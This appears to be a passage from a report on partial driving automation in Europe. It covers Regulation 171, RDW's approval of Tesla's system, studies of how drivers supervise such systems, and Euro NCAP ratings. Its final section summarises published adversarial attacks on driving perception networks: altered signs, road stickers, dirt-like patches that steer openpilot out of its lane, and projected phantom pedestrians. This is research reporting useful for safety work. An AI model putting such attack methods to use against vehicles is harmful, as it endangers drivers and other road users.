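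The system must also judge whether the driver is engaged by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. It has to warn a disengaged driver and eventually stop the car if the driver does not respond. Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024), a Czech account of the original rules, describes a first warning after five seconds without hands on the wheel, followed by sounds or vibration.

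Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer reports to the authority, normally once a year. Under the regulation, an event is a "safety-critical occurrence" only if the system was on during a collision in which somebody needed medical assistance, or in which an airbag or similar protective device fired. This excludes collisions that only scrape a wing. It also excludes crashes that the driver prevented at the last moment, although these would reveal a good deal about the function.

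### The 01 and 02 series

UNECE revises its regulations in numbered series of amendments. For Regulation 171, each series has widened what a Level 2 system may do.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since 22 September 2024 | General requirements for DCAS |
| 01 series | In force since 26 September 2025 | Manoeuvres that the system starts by itself; periods without requests to hold the wheel |
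| 02 series | Applies in the EU from January 2027 | System-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways; stronger driver monitoring; speed-limit and headway assistance; a safety management system at the manufacturer |

The summary of the 01 series comes from GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a database of vehicle rules, which also lists a later supplement on hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) sets out the 02 series and reproduces the minutes of the January 2026 meeting at which UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted the draft. Norway's delegate welcomed the better driver monitoring but feared that the new freedoms would bring DCAS too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier series were safe enough, or had evaluated them before amending them again.

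The chair of the drafting group replied that each series of amendments adds uses and does not fix faults in the previous one. That explains the pace of the amendments but doesn't answer the question about evidence. The chair of the working party then said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome, which suggests that delegations had provided little.

China had a practical reason to ask, since it does not belong to the agreement under which UNECE issues these regulations and is writing its own standard for Level 2 systems. Its industry ministry published a draft for comment in September 2025. The standard would be mandatory for cars sold in China. In January 2026 China's delegate said it was still in development, so its final requirements cannot yet be compared with those of Regulation 171.

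### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

RDW's approval of FSD Supervised, since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, on 10 April 2026 combines Regulation 171 with an Article 39 exemption. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), the exemption allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on all kinds of road, whereas existing rules allow this only on motorways. It also allows the car to adapt its speed to surrounding traffic when it cannot determine the limit with certainty. Further exemptions cover requirements written for systems with separate functions, because these do not fully apply to an end-to-end system.

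Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, came to Europe by the same route. It is a limited precedent for Tesla's system because Ford's approval covers only certain motorways, while Tesla's also covers city streets and country roads.

RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. Using its own equipment, it tested for 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including over 1,000 test runs, in conditions that included busy city traffic and extreme weather. Even so, a function that fails in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs of a single scenario without a failure. RDW spread its runs over many scenarios, so it has fewer for each.

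Most of the 1.8 million kilometres of European driving that RDW cites evidently comes from Tesla's test vehicles. RDW could not have driven that distance in its own tests, because covering it in 3,000 hours would take an average speed of 600 km/h. RDW says that it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own data experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

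The data were used to compare test vehicles with FSD Supervised to recent Teslas without it. This baseline is well chosen because recent European cars already have automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, so the comparison can in principle isolate what FSD Supervised adds. The choice of drivers may make the comparison less fair. Traficom had given Tesla permits under which the company's own drivers tested the system in Finland. If such drivers covered most of the 1.8 million kilometres, the comparison is between alert professionals with FSD Supervised and ordinary owners without it, and part of any advantage may be due to the professionals.

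### Surrogate measures

Serious crashes are too rare for a comparison over 1.8 million kilometres, so researchers often count more frequent events that they expect to accompany crashes, known as surrogate measures. Tesla's European study used hard braking, sharp turns, honking and the use of turn signals, according to UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*, which relays a Reuters investigation of 7 October 2026. Seven road-safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters criticised the small sample and the indirect measures, and concluded that the data do not prove that the system prevents crashes or deaths.

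To see why, write the crash rate as a product:

crashes per km = surrogate events per km × share of those events that end in a crash.

If hard braking becomes half as frequent but each case is twice as likely to end in a crash, safety has not changed. Counting hard braking also misses some crashes. A driver who notices a stopped lorry late will brake hard and add an event to the record, but a car whose network never detects the lorry will drive into it with no hard braking recorded before the impact.

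Turn signal use is even weaker evidence of safe driving. Software that signals before every lane change gets a perfect score because its developers programmed or trained it to signal, which has little to do with whether the lane is free. Honking depends on the person in the driver's seat, who may honk less when supervising the software than when driving.

Surrogate measures can be useful when research has shown that they correlate with crashes. But a correlation found among human drivers may not hold when software does the braking, and Tesla's comparison is between human driving and software driving. Measures based on the positions of the vehicles, such as the shortest time to collision, would be less affected, because they count a near miss regardless of who was steering or how gently.

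### ETSC's objections and RDW's replies

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). ETSC asked for the evidence behind RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". It also asked whether the driver monitoring can recognise a phone in the driver's hand, whether RDW tested the system at night and in other member states, how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use, and how it dealt with the concerns of American defect investigators.

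RDW answered some of this in its public explanation in June. It described the baseline and the test conditions, and confirmed that Tesla provides monthly reports. It had already responded to the American cases in April by pointing out that the software versions differ. In June, RDW mentioned extreme weather but not night driving or long-term use, and gave no figures for how reliably the monitoring detects an inattentive driver. RDW says it cannot always provide details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Secrecy is easier to justify for the design of a network than for a result such as the number of driver interventions per 1,000 kilometres, which would hardly help a competitor build the system.

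In June, ETSC told transport ministers that for RDW's claim to hold, the system must bring a benefit and must not create new risks. Article 39 does not require a benefit, only safety at least equivalent to that under the existing rules. RDW could therefore defend the approval without claiming a benefit. Since it has claimed one, it should be able to support the claim, but the published material does not support it.

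Other authorities asked whether the Dutch tests covered conditions on their own roads. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* reports concerns among Nordic and Dutch regulators about speeding, icy roads and ways to bypass the safeguards against phone use. Traficom looked at overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view, because the system works less well on sharply curved roads, according to Tesla's manual. It also considered what happens when the system makes a sudden mistake on a slippery surface. Before correcting the mistake, a hands-free driver must reach for a steering wheel that may be turning and, in some Teslas, is unusually shaped.

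Traficom's overall view was nevertheless positive. It had observed that the system often makes safer decisions, and in many situations reacts faster, than a human driver. Finland has since recognised the approval.

Monitoring across borders is less settled. According to ETSC, a Swiss representative asked at a meeting on 1 July whether RDW would analyse the reports for every country that adopts its approval. RDW replied only that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there. It is also unclear what counts as a situation. Reuters' *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that Tesla counted three collisions on smaller Dutch roads between 10 April and 5 June, while RDW and the minister said there had been no relevant or noteworthy incidents. Both accounts can be true if the collisions were too minor to meet Regulation 171's definition of a safety-critical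 occurrence.

### How independent was the review?

Tesla courted RDW from the start. Automotive World's *Tesla mired in year-long regulatory processes in EU FSD push*, citing documents reviewed by Business Insider, reports that the company spent about $30,000 to bring RDW staff to its engineering headquarters in California.

The correspondence that Reuters obtained, as recounted by UA.News, shows friction between Tesla and RDW. In April 2025, Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hourly account for each employee. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. Tesla also wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an RDW inspector present, and RDW proposed to monitor part of the testing remotely. RDW agreed to give advance notice of specific tests. Tesla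 also objected to a meeting about software updates.

RDW told Reuters that its dealings with manufacturers do not affect the independence or thoroughness of its work. Playtech's *Tesla a făcut presiuni asupra autorităților europene pentru aprobarea conducerii automate* (2026) points out that the correspondence, much of it redacted, does not prove that the system is unsafe or that the approval was illegal. Some of the exchanges look ordinary, since customers query bills and testers on a public road may need to make arrangements with the manufacturer.

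Who watched the tests is a more serious question. An inspector in the car can see a driver correct the steering or ask to repeat a run, which a manufacturer's report may leave out. RDW's own 1,000 runs partly address this concern, but outsiders would still need the results and a record of who was present to judge how much.

Tesla's safety statistics are also disputed. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* reports that Tesla sent RDW and Swedish officials American crash figures that independent researchers consider misleading. The Dutch minister told parliament that the approval was not based on Tesla's statistics, and RDW said that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. Yet NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW relied in part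 on data from Tesla. These statements are consistent if the minister meant the American figures and RDW meant the European test data, which it had audited. However, RDW also confused matters by telling Reuters that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. According to Reuters, Norway's road authority has told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the system look safer than the data before European regulators do.

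### Speed limits and the European vote

ETSC returned to the subject in a question-and-answer document on 1 December 2026, which SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) summarises. ETSC argues, among other things, that Tesla's speed margin breaches Regulation 171, which forbids a preset margin that makes the system exceed the speed limit it has detected. In ETSC's view, this applies to both the original 50% margin and the 10% margin that RDW approved in November. In a 30 km/h zone, the original margin allowed 45 km/h and the new one allows 33 km/h.

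Traficom reports two reasons for the margin: the system sometimes misreads a limit and would then drive too slowly, and Tesla argues that a car which keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. The risk of misreading supports giving the driver some way to correct the speed, but it does not require a margin that also applies when the system has read the sign correctly. ETSC has the stronger argument, particularly because a setting for exceeding the limit is hardly the kind of new technology for which Article 39 exists.

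The Belgian road-safety organisation Johanna.be tested the system in 30 km/h zones in Brussels in July. According to SicurAUTO.it, the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit. The margin set at the time allowed up to 45 km/h, so the choice of setting may explain part of the result. The wrong limits on the display are a failure of perception or map data, which a smaller margin will not correct.

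Twelve member states now allow the system. The Netherlands approved it, and eleven others have recognised that approval, most recently Italy on 19 November, though Italy still requires hands on the wheel. The EU committee discussed the case in June and October without voting, and its agenda for 15 December sets aside 30 minutes "with possible vote". The twelve states represent 28.6% of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), and 65% is needed. Germany, which supports approval, would bring the total to 47.1%. France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands, TechCentral.ie reports. Without France, supporters would need another 17.9 percentage points from the remaining 13 states. Countries that have recognised the Dutch approval can still vote against it, as Finland's agency has stressed.

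By 1 September, more than 70,000 drivers in the first five countries were already using the system. If the committee rejects the Article 39 proposal, RDW must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national recognitions will also lapse. ETSC knows of no such proposal that the committee has rejected. If the committee agrees, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the adapted rules.

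## Experiments with drivers who supervise the system

At Level 2, the safety argument relies on the driver to correct the errors that learned components make. Tests before approval reveal little about how drivers behave a few weeks after getting the car, so researchers have used in-car cameras to observe them.

### Why better software may not mean fewer crashes

Suppose a function makes *λ* errors per kilometre that would each cause a crash if nobody intervened, and the driver fails to correct a fraction *m* of them in time. The rate of uncorrected errors is

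*u* = *λ* · *m*.

If the function errs once every 1,000 km and the driver misses one error in 1,000, an uncorrected error occurs once every million kilometres. If the developers improve the software so that it errs once every 10,000 km, uncorrected errors become ten times rarer, provided the driver stays equally watchful. But this driver may go for months without seeing an error and start to watch less closely. If the driver now misses one error in 100, uncorrected errors are as frequent as before the improvement. If the driver misses one in 50, they are twice as frequent.

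This can't go on indefinitely, because *m* cannot exceed 1. Software that errs once in 100 million kilometres is safer than all of these combinations, even with the driver asleep. The difficulty arises with less reliable software that works well enough to make drivers less attentive but still needs them to catch its errors.

The fraction *m* also has to reflect the conditions in which errors happen, which may differ from average driving conditions. Suppose a driver would miss 1% of errors in ordinary light and 20% with low sun ahead. If half of the software's errors occur in low sun, because it also impairs the camera, *m* is 10.5%, even if the driver spends very little time in such light.

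### How a car judges its driver

Driver monitoring has to infer attention from behaviour. The simplest method is a torque sensor in the steering column or wheel, which registers turning force and may therefore miss a hand resting on the wheel. Capacitive sensors register touch, and a camera facing the driver can track the head and eyes. Camera software can then look for particular states. *Assisted Driving* (2026), from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers, distinguishes one long look away from the road, repeated short glances, phone use, drowsiness, microsleep and a driver who no longer responds.

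When the software classifies the driver as disengaged, it usually gives a mild warning first and then stronger ones. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, documented the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. The car first showed a small icon, a written message and a flashing blue light on the central display, without sound, for up to about 15 seconds. The icon then turned red and a tone sounded, followed by two tones. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. If the silent first stage lasts 15 seconds, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 400 metres during it.

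### A month with Autopilot

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body where Mueller works, ran this study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team lent the cars to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each drove for a month while cameras recorded the face, the hands, the display and the road. Together they drove 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every five kilometres.

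The drivers quickly learned how inattentive they could be without triggering an escalated warning. Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hand on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares for glances away from the road and unrelated activities each rose by 9 points. Drivers took about as long as before to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took it off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

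The first-stage reminders drew some drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a reminder and only 56% of the time during it, because many were looking at the central display, the only place the reminder appeared.

Four drivers triggered 16 lockouts, and one of them triggered 12. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. This suggests that the penalty works, but with so few drivers the trend mostly reflects one person's habits. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of a lockout. Tesla has since changed its monitoring, partly through a recall, so the figures are better evidence of how people adapt to a monitoring system than of how Tesla's current cars work.

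### Four weeks with Pilot Assist

In *Rinse and repeat*, the second IIHS and MIT study, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) examined whether people do more things unrelated to driving with the system on than off. They lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers analysed 138.8 hours of driving on motorway-like roads. Two software updates during the project divided the drivers into three groups: A drove before both updates, B between them and C after both. The first update kept lane centring active more of the time, and the second made the warnings more insistent.

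The table shows the share of time drivers spent handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, drinking, grooming themselves or doing something similar.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, unassisted | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, unassisted | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

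Groups A and B began cautiously and then more than tripled their distraction with Pilot Assist. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Weighted by hours driven, group A was distracted for about 11% of the month's driving with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B for about 11% and 12%. The evidence for these two groups shows a change over time, so IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) overstates the result when it says that all three groups were distracted more often with the system than without it.

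The change is also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours, so the 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. Group C supplied far more data, but its training had stressed the benefits of the system, and the team had recruited drivers with more motorway mileage for it. Nobody can tell from this study whether the software, the training or the choice of drivers made group C so distracted, but the more insistent warnings did not prevent the distraction.

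### Hands on the wheel or off

Regulators have put much effort into deciding whether drivers may let go of the wheel, and fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise have made the question more urgent. Keeping a hand on the wheel should save the time it takes to reach for it, but the driver may still fail to act.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the system did not brake or steer to avoid it. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. They had received instructions about the system's limits, reminders to supervise, or both, and the reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the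 wheel. The drivers who crashed apparently saw the object and expected the car to avoid it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) compared drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel with drivers who did not have to. The requirement did not affect when drivers responded. All the drivers who crashed had reported high trust in the system. The paper describes the same set-up and number of drivers (76) as the previous paper, so the two should count as one experiment.

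How a system shares the steering may matter more. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small corrections within the lane, and others resist or disengage. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which drivers whose cars shared the steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The difference is large, but it is based on what people say, and different cars attract different buyers. InsideEVs raised the same caution about an earlier IIHS survey, in which users of Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise were more willing to let go of the wheel than users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

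### Takeover time at Level 3

Under UN Regulation 157, if a Level 3 driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request begins. During this transition period, the car must keep driving safely. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, compared with which 10 seconds looks generous. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet and responded faster in urgent situations.

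Some drivers, however, take much longer than the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people take over in a motorway simulator with no emergency and no deadline, sometimes while reading. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Part of this spread is harmless, since people who have time will use it. Still, some drivers will take longer than 10 seconds, and the regulation allows for this by requiring the car to stop itself. But a car stopped in a motorway lane can cause a crash. Takeover time alone is also an incomplete measure of a safe handover, because a driver may react quickly without having understood the traffic.

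These figures are more worrying for Level 2. In the example of the stationary lorry at the start, the driver had a little over 2.5 seconds before the required braking became severe. The Autopilot drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after a reminder, but a car whose network has missed a lorry gives the driver no prompt.

### The monitor's own errors

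A driver-facing camera usually feeds a neural network that estimates where the driver is looking. The monitor is then a learned component too, and it can err by missing a distracted driver or warning an attentive one.

To measure both, testers need an independent record of what the driver was doing. They can ask drivers on a test track to look at a phone, then record how often and how soon the monitor detects it. Or they can film ordinary driving and have people label all the footage, including the stretches without warnings.

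Suppose a driver is distracted in 50 of 1,000 ten-second periods. The monitor detects 90% of the distracted periods and warns in 2% of the attentive ones. That gives 45 correct warnings, 5 misses and 19 false alarms. About 30% of the warnings are false, and the driver receives about seven false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

In the Autopilot study, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of the first-stage reminders for which their hands were visible on video. These were false alarms under the system's own hands-on rule. The share fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth because drivers had begun to let go of the wheel more often, so more of the reminders were justified. The sensor itself had not been improved. A monitor's share of false alarms therefore depends on the drivers as well as the sensor,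 and comparing two monitors by this figure is misleading unless their drivers behave alike.

Misses are harder to count. Mueller and colleagues labelled only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so a miss rate can't be calculated from their data. Drivers ended 126 reminders with a knee or another part of the body, which the torque sensor registered as a hand. A camera would detect this, but gaze can be hard to determine from video. The human annotators couldn't determine it for about a third of the first-stage reminders, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. A car's built-in camera may perform better than the study's cameras did, particularly if it uses infrared light, but its makers need to report results for darkness and sunglasses separately, as makers of a pedestrian detector would for children.

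False alarms matter for safety because drivers look for ways to silence them. After complaints about the monitor in its S07, the Chinese brand Deepal let drivers switch off distraction alerts permanently instead of making the monitor more accurate. Euro NCAP criticised Deepal for allowing this.

### How IIHS and Euro NCAP rate the safeguards

IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024. The requirements for the top rating of "good" include monitoring both the driver's gaze and hand position and escalating through several kinds of alert. None of the 14 systems achieved it. Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive was "acceptable", Super Cruise and one version of ProPILOT Assist were "marginal", and 11 were "poor", including BlueCruise, Autopilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports*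 (2024). The Lexus system was "marginal" for driver monitoring, according to Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says*, but did better on attention reminders and shared steering. IIHS also found that many systems worked with occupants unbelted.

Euro NCAP grades the assistance and the safeguards together. Its testers award up to 100 points for vehicle assistance (speed control, distance keeping, steering) and up to 100 for driver engagement. The lower of the two becomes the score for "assistance competence":

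competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement).

A carmaker therefore gains nothing from more capable assistance unless driver engagement keeps up. This is a sensible response to the problem of assistance lulling drivers into inattention. The testers then award up to 100 more points for "safety backup", which covers collision avoidance, system failures and unresponsive drivers. A car needs 160 of the 200 points for "very good", 140 for "good", 120 for "moderate" and 100 for "entry".

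Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) covers nine cars:

| Car | Grade | Assistance competence | Safety backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | Very good | 85% | 92% |
| Toyota bZ4X | Very good | 83% | 89% |
| Renault 5 | Very good | 73% | 92% |
| Kia EV3 | Very good | 74% | 88% |
| XPENG G9 | Good | 71% | 71% |
| Mazda CX-80 | Good | 62% | 79% |
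| Volvo EX30 | Moderate | 62% | 72% |
| MG ZS | Moderate | 65% | 62% |
| Tesla Model S (Autopilot) | Moderate | 30% | 94% |

The Tesla lost points because its system's name and marketing suggested full automation, and because the steering assistance resisted the driver and then switched off when overridden. The Volvo did not lock drivers out of the system even after repeated hands-off alerts.

Adding the two scores weakens the balance principle. The Tesla was graded "moderate" despite scoring 30% for competence, because its emergency functions were excellent. The Kia's "very good" is even stranger, because it received only 5 of 20 points for driver monitoring on its Euro NCAP data sheet. The overall grade is therefore not enough to judge how well a car supervises its driver.

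The rules for 2026 partly address this. Driver monitoring now accounts for 25 of the 100 engagement points, with 20 for detecting distraction and phone use and 5 for hands-on monitoring. A car could still earn the top grade without any of these 25 points. But a car with assisted driving that scores under half in either driver monitoring or shared control now gets no driver-monitoring points in its separate star rating, which buyers know much better. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points in the star rating, where driver monitoring is now worth 25. Some of the other engagement weights remain odd. For example, a system earns 10 points for having a word like "assist" in its name, twice as many as for hands-on monitoring.

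### Can strict monitoring make supervision work?

IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks the safeguards can be fixed. In each category of the first ratings, at least one system did well, and he told PropertyCasualty360 that some fixes might need only a software update. The Autopilot study partly supports his view, because drivers learned the rules of a crude monitor within about a week and could presumably learn stricter ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the warnings earlier, escalating them faster and adapting the sequence to drivers who keep breaking the rules, but they have not tested these changes.

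Sceptics reply that people are poorly suited to watching for something that almost never happens, and that drivers only learn to look attentive when they are monitored. The same study also supports this view, since first-stage reminders became more frequent and drivers spent more of the time around them on other things. Torque sensors make it easy to comply without paying attention, and eye tracking would have made much of that harder. A fair test of strict monitoring would need a system that tracks drivers' eyes closely and doesn't accept a nudge of the wheel as proof of attention.

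The track experiment is harder for advocates of strict monitoring to answer, because its drivers were looking at the object they hit and an eye tracker would have classified them as attentive. If *m* is 28% for such sudden, silent errors, 28 of every 100 end in a crash. With only 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Even 19% is far too high for a developer to treat the driver as a dependable backup.

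Strict driver monitoring is still useful, because a driver who is reading messages will do worse than one who is watching the road. But it can't correct a driver's mistaken belief about what the car will do. An assessor should therefore rely much less on the driver to correct errors that come without warning, such as the car failing to detect a stationary lorry, than errors that develop slowly, such as a drift towards the edge of the lane.

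### What simulators and short trials leave open

Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and participants in a laboratory expect something to happen. Researchers must also stage an error within about an hour, whereas a good function may make one error in months of driving. Participants are on guard after the first staged error, so each can be truly surprised only once. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times fall once people have experienced a takeover.

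Studies on real roads avoid the staging but rarely capture an error. At one serious error per 10,000 km, the Autopilot study would contain about two. It measured how drivers behave between errors, so *m* has to be inferred from that behaviour. Observing 100 errors at this rate would take a million kilometres of filmed driving, and a function with a tenth of the error rate would need ten million.

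A month may also be too short for habits to settle, and Mueller and colleagues could not say whether behaviour had stabilised by the fourth week. The volunteers were driving an unfamiliar car with an unfamiliar system, had received training that few buyers get, and knew that cameras were recording them. Further MIT research is following Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods.

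## Attack experiments on learned perception

An attacker who never touches the car can change the scene in front of it to cause errors that a Level 2 driver has to catch. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such changes can mislead a neural network, but they disagree about how much this matters for cars on the road.

### Why a small change can mislead a network

Suppose a network computes a score for "stop sign" from the brightness values in an image and reports a sign if the score is high enough. Real networks are far more complicated, but for very small changes the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum. If someone changes each brightness value by an amount *δᵢ*, never larger than *ε*, the score changes by

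Δ*s* = Σ *wᵢδᵢ*, which can reach at most *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*|.

Here *wᵢ* is the influence of value *i* on the score. If 10,000 values each have an influence of 0.01 and each change by 1% of the brightness range, random changes such as camera noise mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. An adversarial example aligns the changes so that they all push the score in the same direction, which moves it by 1, a hundred times as much. A network can therefore cope well with noise, dirt and rain and still fail on an altered image that looks almost the same as the original to a person.

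An attacker on the road can't adjust every pixel of the camera image, so physical attacks use a sticker, poster or screen to change a small area a lot. The pattern has to keep working as the car approaches and the angle and light change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's inner workings. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't, and usually designs the pattern on a publicly available network and hopes that it also works on the one in the car. Most carmakers keep their software secret, so black-box attacks are the more realistic test for production cars.

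### Signs and lane markings, 2018 and 2019

Altered stop signs made the subject well known in 2018. In one experiment, Eykholt and colleagues used printed patterns to hide a stop sign from an object detector. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) cites a success rate of about 63.5% for that experiment at distances of up to 30 feet (9 metres), and reports 61% when repeating it. These figures measure how often the detector missed the sign, not whether a car would have driven past it.

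Attacks on commercial products followed in 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently misled one car's commercial sign reader in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the reader's software. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), stickers on the road caused a Tesla to steer into the oncoming lane. The same team also steered a Tesla with a gamepad after breaking into its Autopilot computer. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind that break-in with updates in 2017 and 2018. The sticker attack did not rely on a comparable programming error that a patch could remove.

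Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be prepared to do so. The strength of that argument depends on how much time the driver has to react.

### A patch on the road

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested whether an attack could steer a car out of its lane before the driver would typically react. The car ran openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They designed road patches that looked like dirt and left the real lane lines visible, but made the network detect bent lines. An attack counted as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for drivers' reaction time to road hazards. This meant moving 0.735 metres sideways on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

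A single misread image achieves almost nothing, because openpilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 72 km/h, one successful frame shifts the car by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore had to mislead the network in frame after frame, while the car's own movement kept changing the view. Sato and colleagues included this movement in their calculations. Their four tests each covered a different part of the chain from patch to crash:

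| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Real camera footage, with the patch and the car's response added by computer | Success in 97.5% to 100% of 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Miniature road at 1:12 scale | Printed patch in front of a stationary openpilot camera | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | openpilot software in a simulated car | Collision with a barrier or lorry from all 18 starting positions |
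| Toyota Camry at 45 km/h | Real car, with the effect of the patch fed directly into the software | Collision with cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

In the Camry, the collision warning sounded in only five of the ten attack runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never engaged. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) also found openpilot highly susceptible to patches, but found emergency braking more promising, especially with its own sensor. The difference may arise because the Camry, according to Toyota's manual, brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids false alarms but leaves little time.

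The team never placed a patch on a real road in front of a moving car. The patches on the recorded drives were also large, at 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and the success rate fell to 66% for patches 12 metres long. The attack was white-box and mainly targeted a version of openpilot from December 2019. Patches designed for one version of openpilot's lane detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average.

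The experiment also did not measure any driver's reaction. Someone holding the wheel may feel it turn and correct it in much less than 2.5 seconds, whereas a hands-free driver has to reach for the wheel first. A car that strays 30 centimetres over the line also crashes only if there is something to hit. Even so, 0.9 seconds is too short for Tesla's reply to be conclusive. The reply is a better answer to the Tencent stickers, which worked on a stretch of road without lane lines. On roads that already had real lines, the 12-metre false lines added by Sato and colleagues diverted openpilot in only 2.5% of scenarios.

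### Pedestrians made of light

Attackers can sometimes deceive a driving system with pictures of ordinary objects, without a specially calculated pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked from 29 to 23 km/h. They also inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second or less, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, a camera that warns drivers but does not control the car, issued false notifications in similar tests.

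These phantoms work because developers trained the detector to recognize pedestrians and signs by their appearance, but not to tell real ones from projections. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing solid in its path. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry". That would be reasonable, since a car that ignored its camera whenever its radar detected nothing might hit a real pedestrian.

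*bAdvertisement* (2022) applied the idea to a printed advertisement, which a Mobileye 630 PRO read as a traffic sign. It also shows a Tesla that displayed a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light. Nobody had attacked the car in either case, so these errors are functional insufficiencies.

### Poisoned training data

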